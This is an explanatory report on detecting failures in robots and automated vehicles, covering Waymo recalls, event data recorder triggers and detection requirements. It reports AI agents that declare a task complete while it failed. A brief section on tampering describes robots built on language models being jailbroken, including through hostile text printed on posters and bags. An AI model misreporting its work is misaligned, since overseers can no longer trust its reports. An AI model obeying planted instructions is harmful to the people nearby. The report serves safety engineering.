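ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) deals with road vehicles that behave dangerously even though every part works. It distinguishes "functional insufficiencies" from malfunctions, which the older ISO 26262 series covers. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign, or in performance, for example if a sensor's range is too short.

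An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition, a specific feature of the situation, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's limited accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. Harm follows only if someone could be hurt, such as a driver close behind, and nobody regains control in time. In Starship's account of the Tallinn collision, the triggering conditions were darkness and a lit billboard.

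ISO acknowledges that one could call these insufficiencies design faults. It keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes the intended behaviour is safe and addresses deviations from it. A fault detector that relies on the same assumption would miss a robot dropping a shiny saline bag if the specification does not mention such bags, because the robot has not deviated from the specification.

The available signals of these errors are mostly indirect, such as two sensors disagreeing, an object flickering in and out of the robot's list of detected objects, or a person taking over from the robot. The errors are hard to detect mainly because the robot's action, its log and its monitor may all depend on the same wrong estimate. If the hospital robot's cameras miss a transparent tube, a distance monitor that uses those cameras will report a clear path.

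*Embodied Turing Machines* (2026), which classifies failures of robot programs, notes that a program's trace shows what the program measured, which may differ from what happened, so the researchers checked their examples against video. Alt and colleagues see the same problem in automated safety checks, because software has to perceive and interpret the world before it can check anything. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as a touch sensor, helps more than a second camera feeding the same network.

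Errors of judgement can be easier to catch, because the robot may have recorded the hazard it mishandled. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road in San Antonio. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the company's cars could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down, yet fail to stop. A monitor could in principle have flagged that the car had detected deep water and was still moving forward.

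An agent's memory can also fail. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer directing traffic, then lost sight of the officer behind crossing vehicles. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The collision made the error obvious, but if the other vehicle had arrived three seconds later, the car's records would have shown an uneventful crossing.

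### Leaving the intended domain

An agent can leave its operating domain by moving somewhere new, or because conditions change around it while it stays in place, as when a cleaner mops the corridor it is in. People can also use a machine outside its domain. ISO gives the example of a driver who switches on a motorway function in a city, where the vehicle then fails to react to a stop sign.

The signals are simple when the limit is a number or a line on a map, because a program can compare the robot's position with the permitted wards, or its load with the five-kilogram limit. But many limits depend on perception, and a car that does not recognise a road closure gets no signal that it has left its domain. Between early April and mid-June 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs they did not recognise and into freeway construction zones, as Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled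 again after software issue* (2026) reports. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

The limit of a policy's training examples is less visible but causes similar trouble. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore say that a policy with 95% accuracy in a laboratory often drops to 60% in the field. This is a general figure, not a measurement of a particular robot, but even half that drop would matter on a ward.

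### Tasks that fail quietly

A task fails when the robot's movements do not produce the intended result. For example, the robot might drop a bag, set it down at the wrong bed, or try the same grasp forty times. Some of these failures have clear signals, such as gripper jaws that close completely because nothing is between them, a drop in measured weight, or a timer that runs out. Many of the monitors that researchers build for learned policies are meant to catch the rest.

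The worst failures end with a normal completion message. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) examined failures in tasks such as packing syringes and meshing gears. Putting the object in the wrong place accounted for 49% of all failures, and in 93% of those cases the program finished without an error. So about 46% of all failures would have looked like successes to anyone who checked only for error messages.

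*RoboRSI* (2026) classifies 5,008 failed episodes and uses the category "premature completion" for those in which the agent declares success but the simulator reports failure. A hospital has no simulator to report the failure, so it needs an independent check, such as a scale under the shelf or a nurse who scans the bag.

### Correct actions in the wrong setting

A robot can carry out each step of a task competently and still create a hazard. For example, a kitchen robot asked to warm some soup might recognise a steel bowl, grip it well, place it in the microwave, close the door properly and press start. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler, and Perlo and colleagues describe a humanoid setting a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

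No force limit or fault check reacts to any of these actions, and a task monitor records a success. The only early warning comes from understanding the scene, such as recognizing that the bowl is metal or that the person is two years old. The harm may also occur later and somewhere else. Alt and colleagues point out that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact.

A detector for this category has to combine the instruction with the objects and people present to predict a consequence. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), one of several sets of household hazard tests, therefore gives each model a user's goal and images of the surroundings. Alt and colleagues note that models able to identify a risk in the abstract have still acted unsafely in concrete situations. If the detector is a model of the same family as the policy, it may also miss the same hazards.

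### Bad stops and lost connections

An agent can fail to stop, or stop where it creates a new danger. Trying to reach a safe state can also do harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 while pulling over after a collision. A monitor can detect a failed stop by comparing the stop command with the motion of the wheels.

A stop that obstructs people, as with the robot at the fire door, is harder to detect. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that Waymo robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock in San Francisco during widespread power cuts in December 2025. A monitor that checks each car separately could miss this problem, because one stationary car is a minor nuisance. A map showing the other cars, or a count of the vehicles queuing behind, would reveal it. Stops can also last too long. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation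 Models* (2026) lists failure to resume after stopping among its causes of failure.

Some agents depend on a remote person for help, and the connection to that person can fail at either end. A dead radio link causes missing heartbeats and unanswered messages, but a supervisor can easily overlook it when short dropouts are common, because a disconnected robot can look like one that has nothing to report.

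The supervisor may also be busy with another robot while the link works perfectly. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore warn that people who monitor several systems at once may respond to hazards more slowly, trust the machines too much, or lose confidence in them and override them unnecessarily. Network tests can't detect an overloaded supervisor. The time between a robot's request and a person's acknowledgement is a better measure, although someone can press "acknowledge" without looking.

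### Tampering and hostile instructions

A person may alter a machine's parts or software, mislead its sensors, or give it instructions that get around its limits. Perlo and colleagues note that robots built on language models inherit those models' weakness to jailbreaking, the use of prompts that bypass safety rules. Hostile instructions can be written as well as spoken. Alt and colleagues describe trials on real robots that used text on posters and bags.

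Possible signs of an attack include a failed login, software that does not match the manufacturer's signature, or movement that does not correspond to any task. An attacker with a valid account may produce none of these, and someone who controls the machine may also control its logs. A poster made to mislead the agent may also go unnoticed, because it appears in the camera image like any other object.

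ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers for vehicles. This division suits specialists but can be a poor fit for incident detection. If an arm suddenly swings towards a patient, the monitor has to stop it before anyone knows whether an attacker or a bug caused the movement. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore also argue that separate treatment misses the combined risks.

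### Slow decline and shared faults

Grippers wear, lenses get dirty, and software updates change behaviour in unintended ways. These problems show up as a trend, such as a grip that slips on one delivery in 500 in March and one in 200 by June. If a monitor keeps updating its baseline from recent data, the baseline will shift with the decline and can hide it. If engineers update the policy and the monitor together, they may also lose the old baseline.

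The second form of the problem is one fault copied to every machine. The flood recall covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. A fault like this can occur often across the fleet even if it is rare in each vehicle. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, or roughly 130 per vehicle at that fleet size. A hypothetical fault that appeared once in 100,000 rides would occur about five times a week across the fleet, but only about once in 15 years in a single car.

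Pooling records from the whole fleet solves part of the problem, provided that each vehicle notices its own event. Comparing vehicles doesn't reveal a fault they all share, because none stands out. Detecting that kind of fault requires a reference from outside the fleet. In Austin, the school district supplied one by listing 19 times that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district also listed at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the software.

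The wider federal investigation also gives reason to doubt the remedy, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A protocol therefore needs to keep checking for the original event after an update, preferably with evidence from outside the updated system.

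### One event in several categories

Suppose the hospital robot's camera freezes because of a hardware or software fault. The robot then leaves its operating domain by driving onto a wet floor, which its designers had excluded. It falls, makes unwanted contact with a bed, and ends up obstructing the doorway.

Researchers who study robot failures usually pick one main label, but they use different rules:

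- *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) labels the earliest error that led to the failure, which here is the frozen camera.
- *Embodied Turing Machines* starts from the first error that the robot never recovered from, then classifies it by the smallest change that would have prevented it. This might be a missing check that the image is still changing.
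- Wang and colleagues give priority to an irreversible event, such as the fall, and add up to two descriptions of what went wrong, such as a loss of balance.

Each rule helps someone who wants to know what to repair, but a detection protocol should keep all the labels because a different monitor could have caught each step. The image check would have caught the problem first, then a floor sensor, then the tilt sensor. If the hospital records only the frozen camera, it will also undercount falls.

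The Waymo freeway closures also combine a perception error, a place where the cars should not have been and a fault shared by the fleet. The company's November recall filing listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies. Waymo had already issued a recall over freeway construction zones in June. An investigator could count the later incidents as a new failure or a repeat of the old one, depending on which label they use.

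### How often these failures happen

No published source gives comparable rates for all ten categories. Road crashes have the best data, and those data mostly describe contact.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. Of the 1,437 that involved light vehicles, 31% were rear-end collisions, and in 97% of those, another vehicle struck the automated one. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes with its automated driving system engaged.

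These figures suggest that other drivers' mistakes cause many of the collisions, but a car that stops for no good reason would also be likely to get hit from behind. The analysis also lacks the data needed to calculate a collision rate, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

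Crash counts also depend on how well manufacturers detect crashes. NHTSA notes that a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. The problem is worst for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, where the manufacturer may never learn of a crash.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) comes closer to a usable rate. The institute, which US insurers fund, examined 736 public-road crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was engaged. It judged that a person would probably have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or about 1.3 per million miles, which was 68% below the human rate in the same places.

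The filter was necessary because people report only about half of all crashes, by the institute's estimate, while companies risk penalties for omitting one that qualifies. But the filter depends on the researchers' judgement of what a reasonable person would do. The result also varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. No other company published its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

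Waymo's own analysis covers more than five times as many driverless miles. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark, or 55 fewer. This implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo has an interest in the result, although the analysis uses crashes that the company must report to NHTSA.

There is much less evidence about workplace robots. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, but their survey gives no counts. Without the number of robots or hours worked, nobody can tell whether the robots became more dangerous or just more common. The ASTM and Enterprise Singapore paper describes workplace hazards but gives no injury figures.

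Researchers studying robots in public places depend largely on incident repositories. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) calls their coverage uneven and says they are especially inconsistent in recording the interaction between person and agent. News coverage probably skews these records too, since a delivery robot hit by a bus makes headlines but one that forces a wheelchair user off the pavement may not.

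Laboratory studies record attempts as well as failures, so they can report failure rates. The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested completed 34% of 456 tasks using only the robot's sensors. Attempts that reached a stage requiring the robot to move its body failed there 45% of the time, compared with 20% for stages such as opening a door. The researchers chose hard tasks, ran everything in simulation and used AI agents to label the failures. The results help show where attempts fail, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many failures to expect per thousand deliveries.

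### Harms that protocols usually leave out

Most detection protocols focus on injury, damage and loss of control. Perlo and colleagues classify the risks of embodied AI as physical, informational, economic and social. Their survey covers robots that record people without consent, repeat false information, discriminate or displace workers. It also covers emotional dependence, including the distress people may feel when a company alters a robot they are attached to or resets its memory.

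Some of these harms arguably belong in a protocol because the same machine causes them during the same task. The hospital robot's cameras can film a patient being washed while its arm, motors and brakes all work correctly. Unlike a fixed security camera, the robot can carry its cameras into the room. Perlo and colleagues also cite commercial robots that disclosed proprietary information in response to simple prompts. A protocol that covers only physical harm would classify either event as a normal delivery.

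One practical objection is that no sensor reliably detects distress, and a system that tried to infer it from faces and voices would intrude further on privacy. Another is that data protection law already covers part of the problem, so a second reporting channel could duplicate work. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore observe that safety teams need to retain data to learn from incidents, while privacy rules favour keeping less, and that organisations currently keep either too much or too little.

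These objections apply to some harms more than others. A protocol can reasonably require an alarm when someone opens a patient's video without permission or when a camera runs in a room where it should be off, because both events leave a clear digital record. Distress is better identified through complaints and conversations with staff. Job losses matter, but there is no moment at which a robot could raise an alarm about them.

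## How a detection requirement is written

Once a protocol specifies which failures to catch, someone has to turn each one into a rule that an engineer can build to and an inspector can check. "Stop if the arm snags a drip line" isn't precise enough for either. A complete requirement has ten parts. The table shows them for the hospital robot, with hypothetical numbers.

| Part | Requirement for a snagged line |
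| --- | --- |
| Event | A tube, cable or garment attached to a person catches on the arm and pulls tight while the robot is moving |
| Signal | Outside force on the arm: the joint torque readings minus the torque that the arm's own motion and load should produce |
| Threshold | 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water |
| Time window | The force stays above the threshold for 50 milliseconds |
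| Permitted delay | 150 milliseconds from the moment the line goes taut to the flag |
| Missed incidents | No more than 1 in 100 snags in an agreed set of tests |
| False alarms | No more than 1 per 200 deliveries |
| Response | Brake the wheels, let the arm give way until the line is slack, and alert the ward nurse and the supervisor; move again only after a person approves |
| Data saved | Video, torque, position, planned movements and software version, from 20 seconds before the flag to 10 seconds after, protected from overwriting until an engineer has reviewed them |
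| Monitor failure | If torque readings stop, freeze or contradict the motor current for 100 milliseconds, stop clear of people and doorways, fold the arm and report the fault |

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Without the event, the requirement is only a limit of five newtons. Engineers could enforce that limit perfectly and never learn how many snagged lines they miss, because nobody has defined a snagged line. Agreeing on what counts as the event can be hard. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the UN driving rules should count animals as "other road users". Some delegates asked whether an automated car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

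If the requirement doesn't specify the signal, a manufacturer may rely on a camera that can't see transparent tubing. Some rule-writers leave it unspecified so that companies can adopt better sensors later. That is reasonable if the limit on missed incidents is strict and the tests include the hard cases.

The threshold needs a time window. Without one, a single noisy reading could stop the robot in a corridor. If the window is too long, averaging hides a real pull, because 20 newtons for 50 milliseconds averages only 1 newton over a full second. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* avoids this ambiguity by specifying the highest braking rate "averaged over 0.5 second interval".

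Without a permitted delay, a program that reviews the day's video at midnight would comply.

A requirement has to state the false alarm rate and the miss rate together, because a monitor could avoid all false alarms by never raising an alarm, or all misses by always raising one. Each rate also needs a denominator. If the software checks the arm's torque 20 times a second for 16 hours a day, it makes about 1.15 million checks, so a false alarm rate of "1%" could mean 11,500 false alarms per robot each day. If the requirement instead allows one false alarm per 200 deliveries, forty robots that each make 20 deliveries a day would produce four false alarms a day in total, which one supervisor can handle.

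If a requirement doesn't specify a response, the monitor can satisfy it by writing a line in a log. Unless the requirement also specifies which data to save, engineers may learn that the arm stopped but not why it was sticking out. According to TRL, the purpose of saving data from road vehicles is to reconstruct how the system behaved before, during and after the event. For a car, this includes whether the automated system was driving and whether it had asked a person to take over.

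Monitor failure is probably the easiest thing for rule-writers to forget. A dead torque sensor raises no alarms, so its failure looks the same as a week without incidents. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), the UN rule for crash recorders in cars and vans, covers a small part of this problem by requiring the recorder to save the fact that a sensor had failed by the time of a crash.

### How the permitted delay follows from the hazard

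The designers work backwards from the injury to get the 150 milliseconds in the table. Suppose tests show that a taut line and its tape can stretch another 12 centimetres before the needle comes out, and that the robot backs away from a bed at 0.2 metres per second. The needle will come out 0.6 seconds after the line goes taut. The robot needs 4 centimetres to stop, so it has to start braking once the line has stretched 8 centimetres, at 0.4 seconds. The stop command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the brakes, which leaves 0.3 seconds for detection. The designers halve that because some lines will stretch less than the ones they tested.

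The monitor has to finish within those 150 milliseconds. If the pull takes 100 milliseconds to reach five newtons, the 50-millisecond window uses up the rest.

Speed affects the result more than anything else, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 0.3 metres per second, the same robot needs 9 centimetres to stop. That leaves 3 centimetres, or 0.1 seconds, and the brake command uses all of it. No detector is fast enough for a robot that backs away at that speed, so the designers have to prevent the injury rather than rely on detection, for example with a lower speed limit near beds.

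ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, defines a similar quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval, as the time from a fault to the hazardous event that would follow if no safety mechanism acted. Some hazards allow far more time. A monitor could take a minute to notice a robot parked across a fire door, because the robot does no harm until people need the door.

### How reliable the safety function must be

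Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control systems people rely on to prevent injury. Engineers in this field call each protective task a safety function, such as "stop the robot when something pulls on the arm." That function includes the sensor, the computer and the brakes.

ISO 13849-1, a standard for machinery, grades safety functions by performance level, from a (the lowest) to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, both standards limit dangerous failures, which leave people unprotected.

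| Chance of a dangerous failure in any hour | Performance level | SIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | a | None |
| 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 330,000 | b | 1 |
| About 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 1 million | c | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | d | 2 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | e | 3 |

SIL 4 is ten times stricter than SIL 3, and machinery rarely needs it. For functions needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 instead limits the chance that the function fails on demand. SIL 2 then allows between 1 failure in 100 demands and 1 in 1,000.

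A low calculated failure rate isn't enough for a high performance level under ISO 13849-1. The level also depends on whether the system has duplicate channels, how many of its own faults it can detect, and whether one cause could disable both channels at once.

Designers choose the level by asking whether the injury would normally heal, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. The wound from a needle pulled out of a hand normally heals, but the robot works beside beds all day and a sleeping patient can't move away, which leads to level c. If the line carries a drug that keeps the patient's blood pressure up, the injury may be permanent or fatal, and the level rises to e. The robot can't distinguish between the two lines, so its designers should assume the worse case.

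These levels don't limit how often a working monitor misses an incident. Level e allows at most one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, and forty robots working 16 hours a day would take about 43 years to run that many hours. But the requirement in the table also lets a working monitor miss 1 snag in 100. If one delivery in 20,000 ends in a snag, the fleet has about 15 snags a year and misses one roughly every seven years. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from snags missed by a monitor that is working as designed. A company whose monitor has a high performance level still needs to state its rate of missed incidents and show in tests that its monitor achieves that rate.

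### The event data recorder

A car's event data recorder is one of the most precisely specified detectors in any vehicle. It saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings around a crash, but no sound or video. The US rules for recorders, in Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), apply only to vehicles that have one. In 2019, NHTSA dropped a plan to make recorders compulsory because nearly every light vehicle already had one, according to its *Event Data Recorders* (2024).

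Part 563 sets the trigger at a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds along the length of the car. Cars that record sideways motion use the same threshold for that direction. The threshold equals an average acceleration of 14.8 m/s², or about one and a half times gravity. Tyres on a dry road can slow a car at about one times gravity, so an emergency stop alone won't set off the recorder.

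The UN version works in the following order:

1. The recorder continuously writes readings into temporary memory, where new data replace old.
2. It starts the event's clock at the first small jolt, a change of more than 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds, or earlier if the air bag system wakes up or fires.
3. If the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an air bag or similar restraint fires, the recorder copies the data to permanent memory.
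4. It locks the record if a restraint fired, so that a later bump can't erase it. In a car with no such restraint for frontal impacts, a frontal speed change above 25 km/h also locks the record.
5. The permanent memory holds at least three events. When it is full, a new event replaces an unlocked old one.

Records made under the UN rule don't include the location, date, time or any information about the driver, so an investigator has to work out which crash a record belongs to, partly from a count of how many times the car had been started.

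NHTSA's 2024 rule extends the recorded period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from twice to ten times a second. A car at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in 5 seconds and 560 metres in 20, so the longer record is much more likely to include what led to the crash. The rule makes no difference if the crash never sets off the trigger.

Neither rule limits how many crashes a recorder may miss. Such a limit would be meaningless because the Code of Federal Regulations defines an event as a crash or other physical occurrence that reaches the trigger threshold or fires a restraint. A crash that does neither isn't an event, so the recorder has a perfect detection rate by definition.

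### Why the trigger misses a pedestrian

Suppose a 2,000 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h and the two move on together. Momentum stays the same, so their shared speed is

30 × 2,000 ÷ 2,075 ≈ 28.9 km/h.

The car has slowed by about 1.1 km/h, less than a seventh of the change required to set off the trigger, but the pedestrian has gone from standing still to almost 29 km/h and may be dead.

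The impact would still not set off the trigger under more favourable assumptions. If the pedestrian bounced off perfectly, the car would lose 2.2 km/h. If the driver was also braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car would lose another 4.3 km/h in the same 150 milliseconds, for a total of 6.5 km/h, which is below the 8 km/h threshold. With no bounce or braking, the car would have to be travelling at about 221 km/h to reach the threshold. The trigger measures the change in the car's speed, which is a good guide to the danger for people inside the car but almost useless for judging the danger to people outside.

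UN Regulation No. 160 has a separate trigger for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. A car's event data recorder must save and lock its data when the car activates a "vulnerable road user secondary safety system", such as a bonnet that springs up to cushion a person's head. But the regulation doesn't require cars to have such a system, and a car without one has no trigger for these collisions. In a car that has one, the recorder depends on the sensor that activates the system.

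OICA, the international carmakers' association, and CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, have proposed more triggers for the next version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these include automatic emergency braking for a pedestrian or a bicycle. This trigger would save data even when the car stops in time, so investigators would get records of near misses as well as collisions.

The 8 km/h figure would be useless for a hospital robot that moves at one metre per second (3.6 km/h), because the robot could drive straight into a wall without losing 8 km/h. Change of speed is still a more useful signal for a light robot than for a car, because a light robot loses a larger share of its speed when it hits someone. A 150 kg robot that hits a 75 kg person and pushes them along loses a third of its speed.

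### Recording when software is driving

When a driverless car crashes, investigators have no driver to question, and the automated system's data may be the only account of what happened, according to SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021). The draft UN Regulation No. 185 therefore requires an additional recorder called a data storage system for automated driving.

UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* describes two types of data. The first is a log of time-stamped events, such as someone switching the system on or off, the vehicle leaving its operating domain, or the system starting to bring the vehicle to a safe state. The second is a continuous record of the vehicle's movement and sensor information around a triggering event such as a collision. An April 2026 correction to the draft makes camera images compulsory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after.

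The log partly makes up for a weak collision trigger. If a car hits someone gently and then pulls over, the log may show the stop even if the recorder detected no impact. Investigators would know when to look, though they might not have the images.

Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard. A proprietary format would leave them dependent on the company under investigation. UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), the notes of a February meeting, records agreement on how to handle power and communication failures but none on fire-resistant storage. The group postponed a decision on whether automated vehicles also need the older event data recorder.

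The UN texts also contain a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², which is easy to mistake for a recording trigger. GlobalAutoRegs lists it among May 2026 amendments to the companion global regulation, in table rows about falling back to a safe state. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, uses the same figure as the hardest braking a car should aim for during such a manoeuvre, so the new threshold probably has a similar purpose. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop, which gives the driver behind some time to react.

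It would make a poor crash trigger anyway. Drivers sometimes brake that hard without hitting anything, and in the pedestrian collision above, the vehicle's deceleration averages only about 3 m/s² if the impact lasts a tenth of a second.

### Lorries, buses and the last stop

A collision changes a heavier vehicle's speed even less. A 40-tonne lorry that hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h and pushes it along loses about 1.8 km/h. UN Regulation No. 169, which covers event data recorders in heavy vehicles, therefore has triggers that don't depend on a violent jolt. They include sudden deceleration, the activation of a safety system, and the "last stop", which saves data from around the time the vehicle last stopped. The last-stop trigger relies on drivers usually stopping after a serious crash.

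Vehicle makers say that these three triggers are unreliable signs of a crash. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that the saved data may come from before or after a crash, or have nothing to do with one. The two associations consider the sudden-deceleration trigger too sensitive if the recorder has to keep months of data. They would rely on detected collisions, together with air bag systems where a vehicle has them or a new independent trigger. UNECE's *Proposal for new regulation for Approval of Event Data Recorders* reports a similar, earlier complaint from the United States delegate, who said that European members had ignored repeated warnings about technical deficiencies in the last-stop trigger.

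The objection is right that recording every stop creates many false records, since a city bus stops hundreds of times a day, almost always for passengers and traffic lights. But a false record does much less harm than a false stop, because it only uses memory and nobody has to brake, answer an alarm or leave a lift. The makers' alternative is also weakest in the case that worries people most, because a lorry that runs over a cyclist may not deploy an air bag or register a collision. Keeping some data from every stop is a crude method, but it covers that case if the driver stops and the data survive.

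European Commission and Germany's *UN R169* (July 2026) proposes keeping last-stop data in temporary memory, to reduce wear in vehicles that stop often. The memory would hold at least five stops, and the data would be saved permanently only if another trigger occurs or someone turns off the vehicle's master switch. A lorry driver who pulls over and turns off the master switch would preserve the record. The Tallinn bus that hit a delivery robot kept running through the rush hour, so its last-stop record could have been lost after five more stops.

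OICA and CLEPA note that the new UN rules for automated driving define some reporting thresholds by recorder triggers. If the trigger misses a collision, the company may have neither the data nor a prompt to report it.

### How much detection to demand

A hospital can't afford ten-part requirements with strict limits for every possible mishap. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, offers three criteria for deciding where strong detection is worth the cost:

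- **Stakes:** how serious the consequences of a failure could be.
- **Reversibility:** how easily someone could undo the action.
- **Affordances:** what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

The report covers software agents that book flights or move money, and it treats sending a message or deleting a record as irreversible. The first two criteria transfer easily to robots. If the hospital robot leaves clean towels at the wrong bed, someone can move them, but a spilled drug can't be recovered. Affordances need some adapting, and for a robot they would include its speed, reach and strength, and whether it can choose its own route or grip.

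The criteria also suggest changing the level of detection during a task. The robot might need only a simple obstacle sensor in an empty basement corridor at night, then a torque monitor and a second camera once it is within arm's reach of a patient. This would save money. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. Because no single control catches everything, it recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

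These criteria overlap with those in ISO 13849-1, which also separates injuries that heal from those that don't. ISO 13849-1 adds how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way, both of which matter a great deal on a ward. Partnership on AI adds the agent's freedom of action, which matters much more for a learned policy than for a machine that repeats one programmed movement. A company writing requirements for a robot should probably use all of these criteria. Only ISO 13849-1 turns the answers into a number, and as the drip line showed, that number is a poor guide to how often a working monitor gets things wrong.

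### Numerical limits or a safety case

Rule-writers can put the numbers in the rule itself, as Part 563 does, or they can state the outcome they want and make the company prove that its machine achieves it. The company does this with a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The UN's global regulation on automated driving mostly takes the second approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, finds no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft and quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". US federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules.

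The best argument for numerical requirements is that an outsider can check whether they are met. A laboratory can crash a car, read the recorder and see whether it saved the data, without trusting the manufacturer's reasoning. This matters most in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no approval before sale, so a bad safety case could go unreviewed until someone got hurt. Every company also has to meet the same numbers, whereas the outcome of a safety case may depend on how well the company writes and how much time the reviewer has.

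The best argument for safety cases is that a fixed trigger can miss collisions with pedestrians. Every manufacturer could comply fully with the 8 km/h trigger while its recorders ignored these collisions, and the trigger would not reveal the gap. A company that had to argue that its recorder captures serious collisions would have to explain the gap or close it. Safety cases can also adapt to new machines such as hospital robots, for which nobody could have written a sensible limit on arm force in a rule meant for cars.

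That advantage depends on reviewers who ask for evidence, and the UN guidance doesn't always make this easy. One revision proposed in April 2026 deals with testing how people respond when an automated system needs them to take over. It would remove the references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, and have companies describe their reasoning instead. Another proposal from the same meeting encourages companies to show the calculations behind the number of participants they choose. The second proposal is much more useful to reviewers because they can check a calculation by redoing it, which they can't do with a description.

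A detection requirement is stronger when it sets a fixed number and requires a safety case to justify it. An inspector can hang a weight of just over five newtons on the robot's arm and check that the monitor flags the pull within 150 milliseconds. The safety case should explain why the limit is five newtons, which lines come loose under a weaker pull, and what protects the patients attached to them.

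## Detecting contact and loss of control

The requirement for the snagged drip line depends on one signal, the outside force on the robot's arm. A touch-sensitive skin could measure that force directly, but it would have to cover the whole arm and survive daily cleaning. Engineers more often estimate the force from the angle and speed of each joint and the torque (turning force) that drives it, which the arm needs to measure anyway to move.

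*Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) compares eight methods of detecting collisions and rates the momentum observer best overall. The robot arm makers KUKA and Franka Emika have built this method into commercial products.

### How the momentum observer works

Someone pushing a loaded shopping trolley knows roughly how fast it should pick up speed. If it suddenly slows, a wheel has probably caught on something. The momentum observer makes the same comparison with numbers:

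1. The arm's momentum is p = M(q) × q̇. Here q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for the speeds at which they change, and M(q) for the arm's inertia, which depends on its pose. An outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one.
2. Torque changes momentum: dp/dt = τ_m + τ_ext − β. The motors supply τ_m, and anything touching the arm supplies τ_ext. The term β covers gravity and the effect of the joints' motion on each other. This version ignores friction.
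3. The program can calculate every term except τ_ext. It puts its current estimate, r, in that place and adds up the changes over time to get a predicted momentum, p̂. So dp̂/dt = τ_m − β + r.
4. It then updates the estimate from the gap between measured and predicted momentum: r = K(p − p̂). The gain K sets how quickly the estimate responds. The prediction starts at the measured value, so r starts at zero.

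Taking the rate of change of both sides in step 4, and substituting steps 2 and 3, makes the motor and gravity terms cancel:

dr/dt = K(τ_ext − r)

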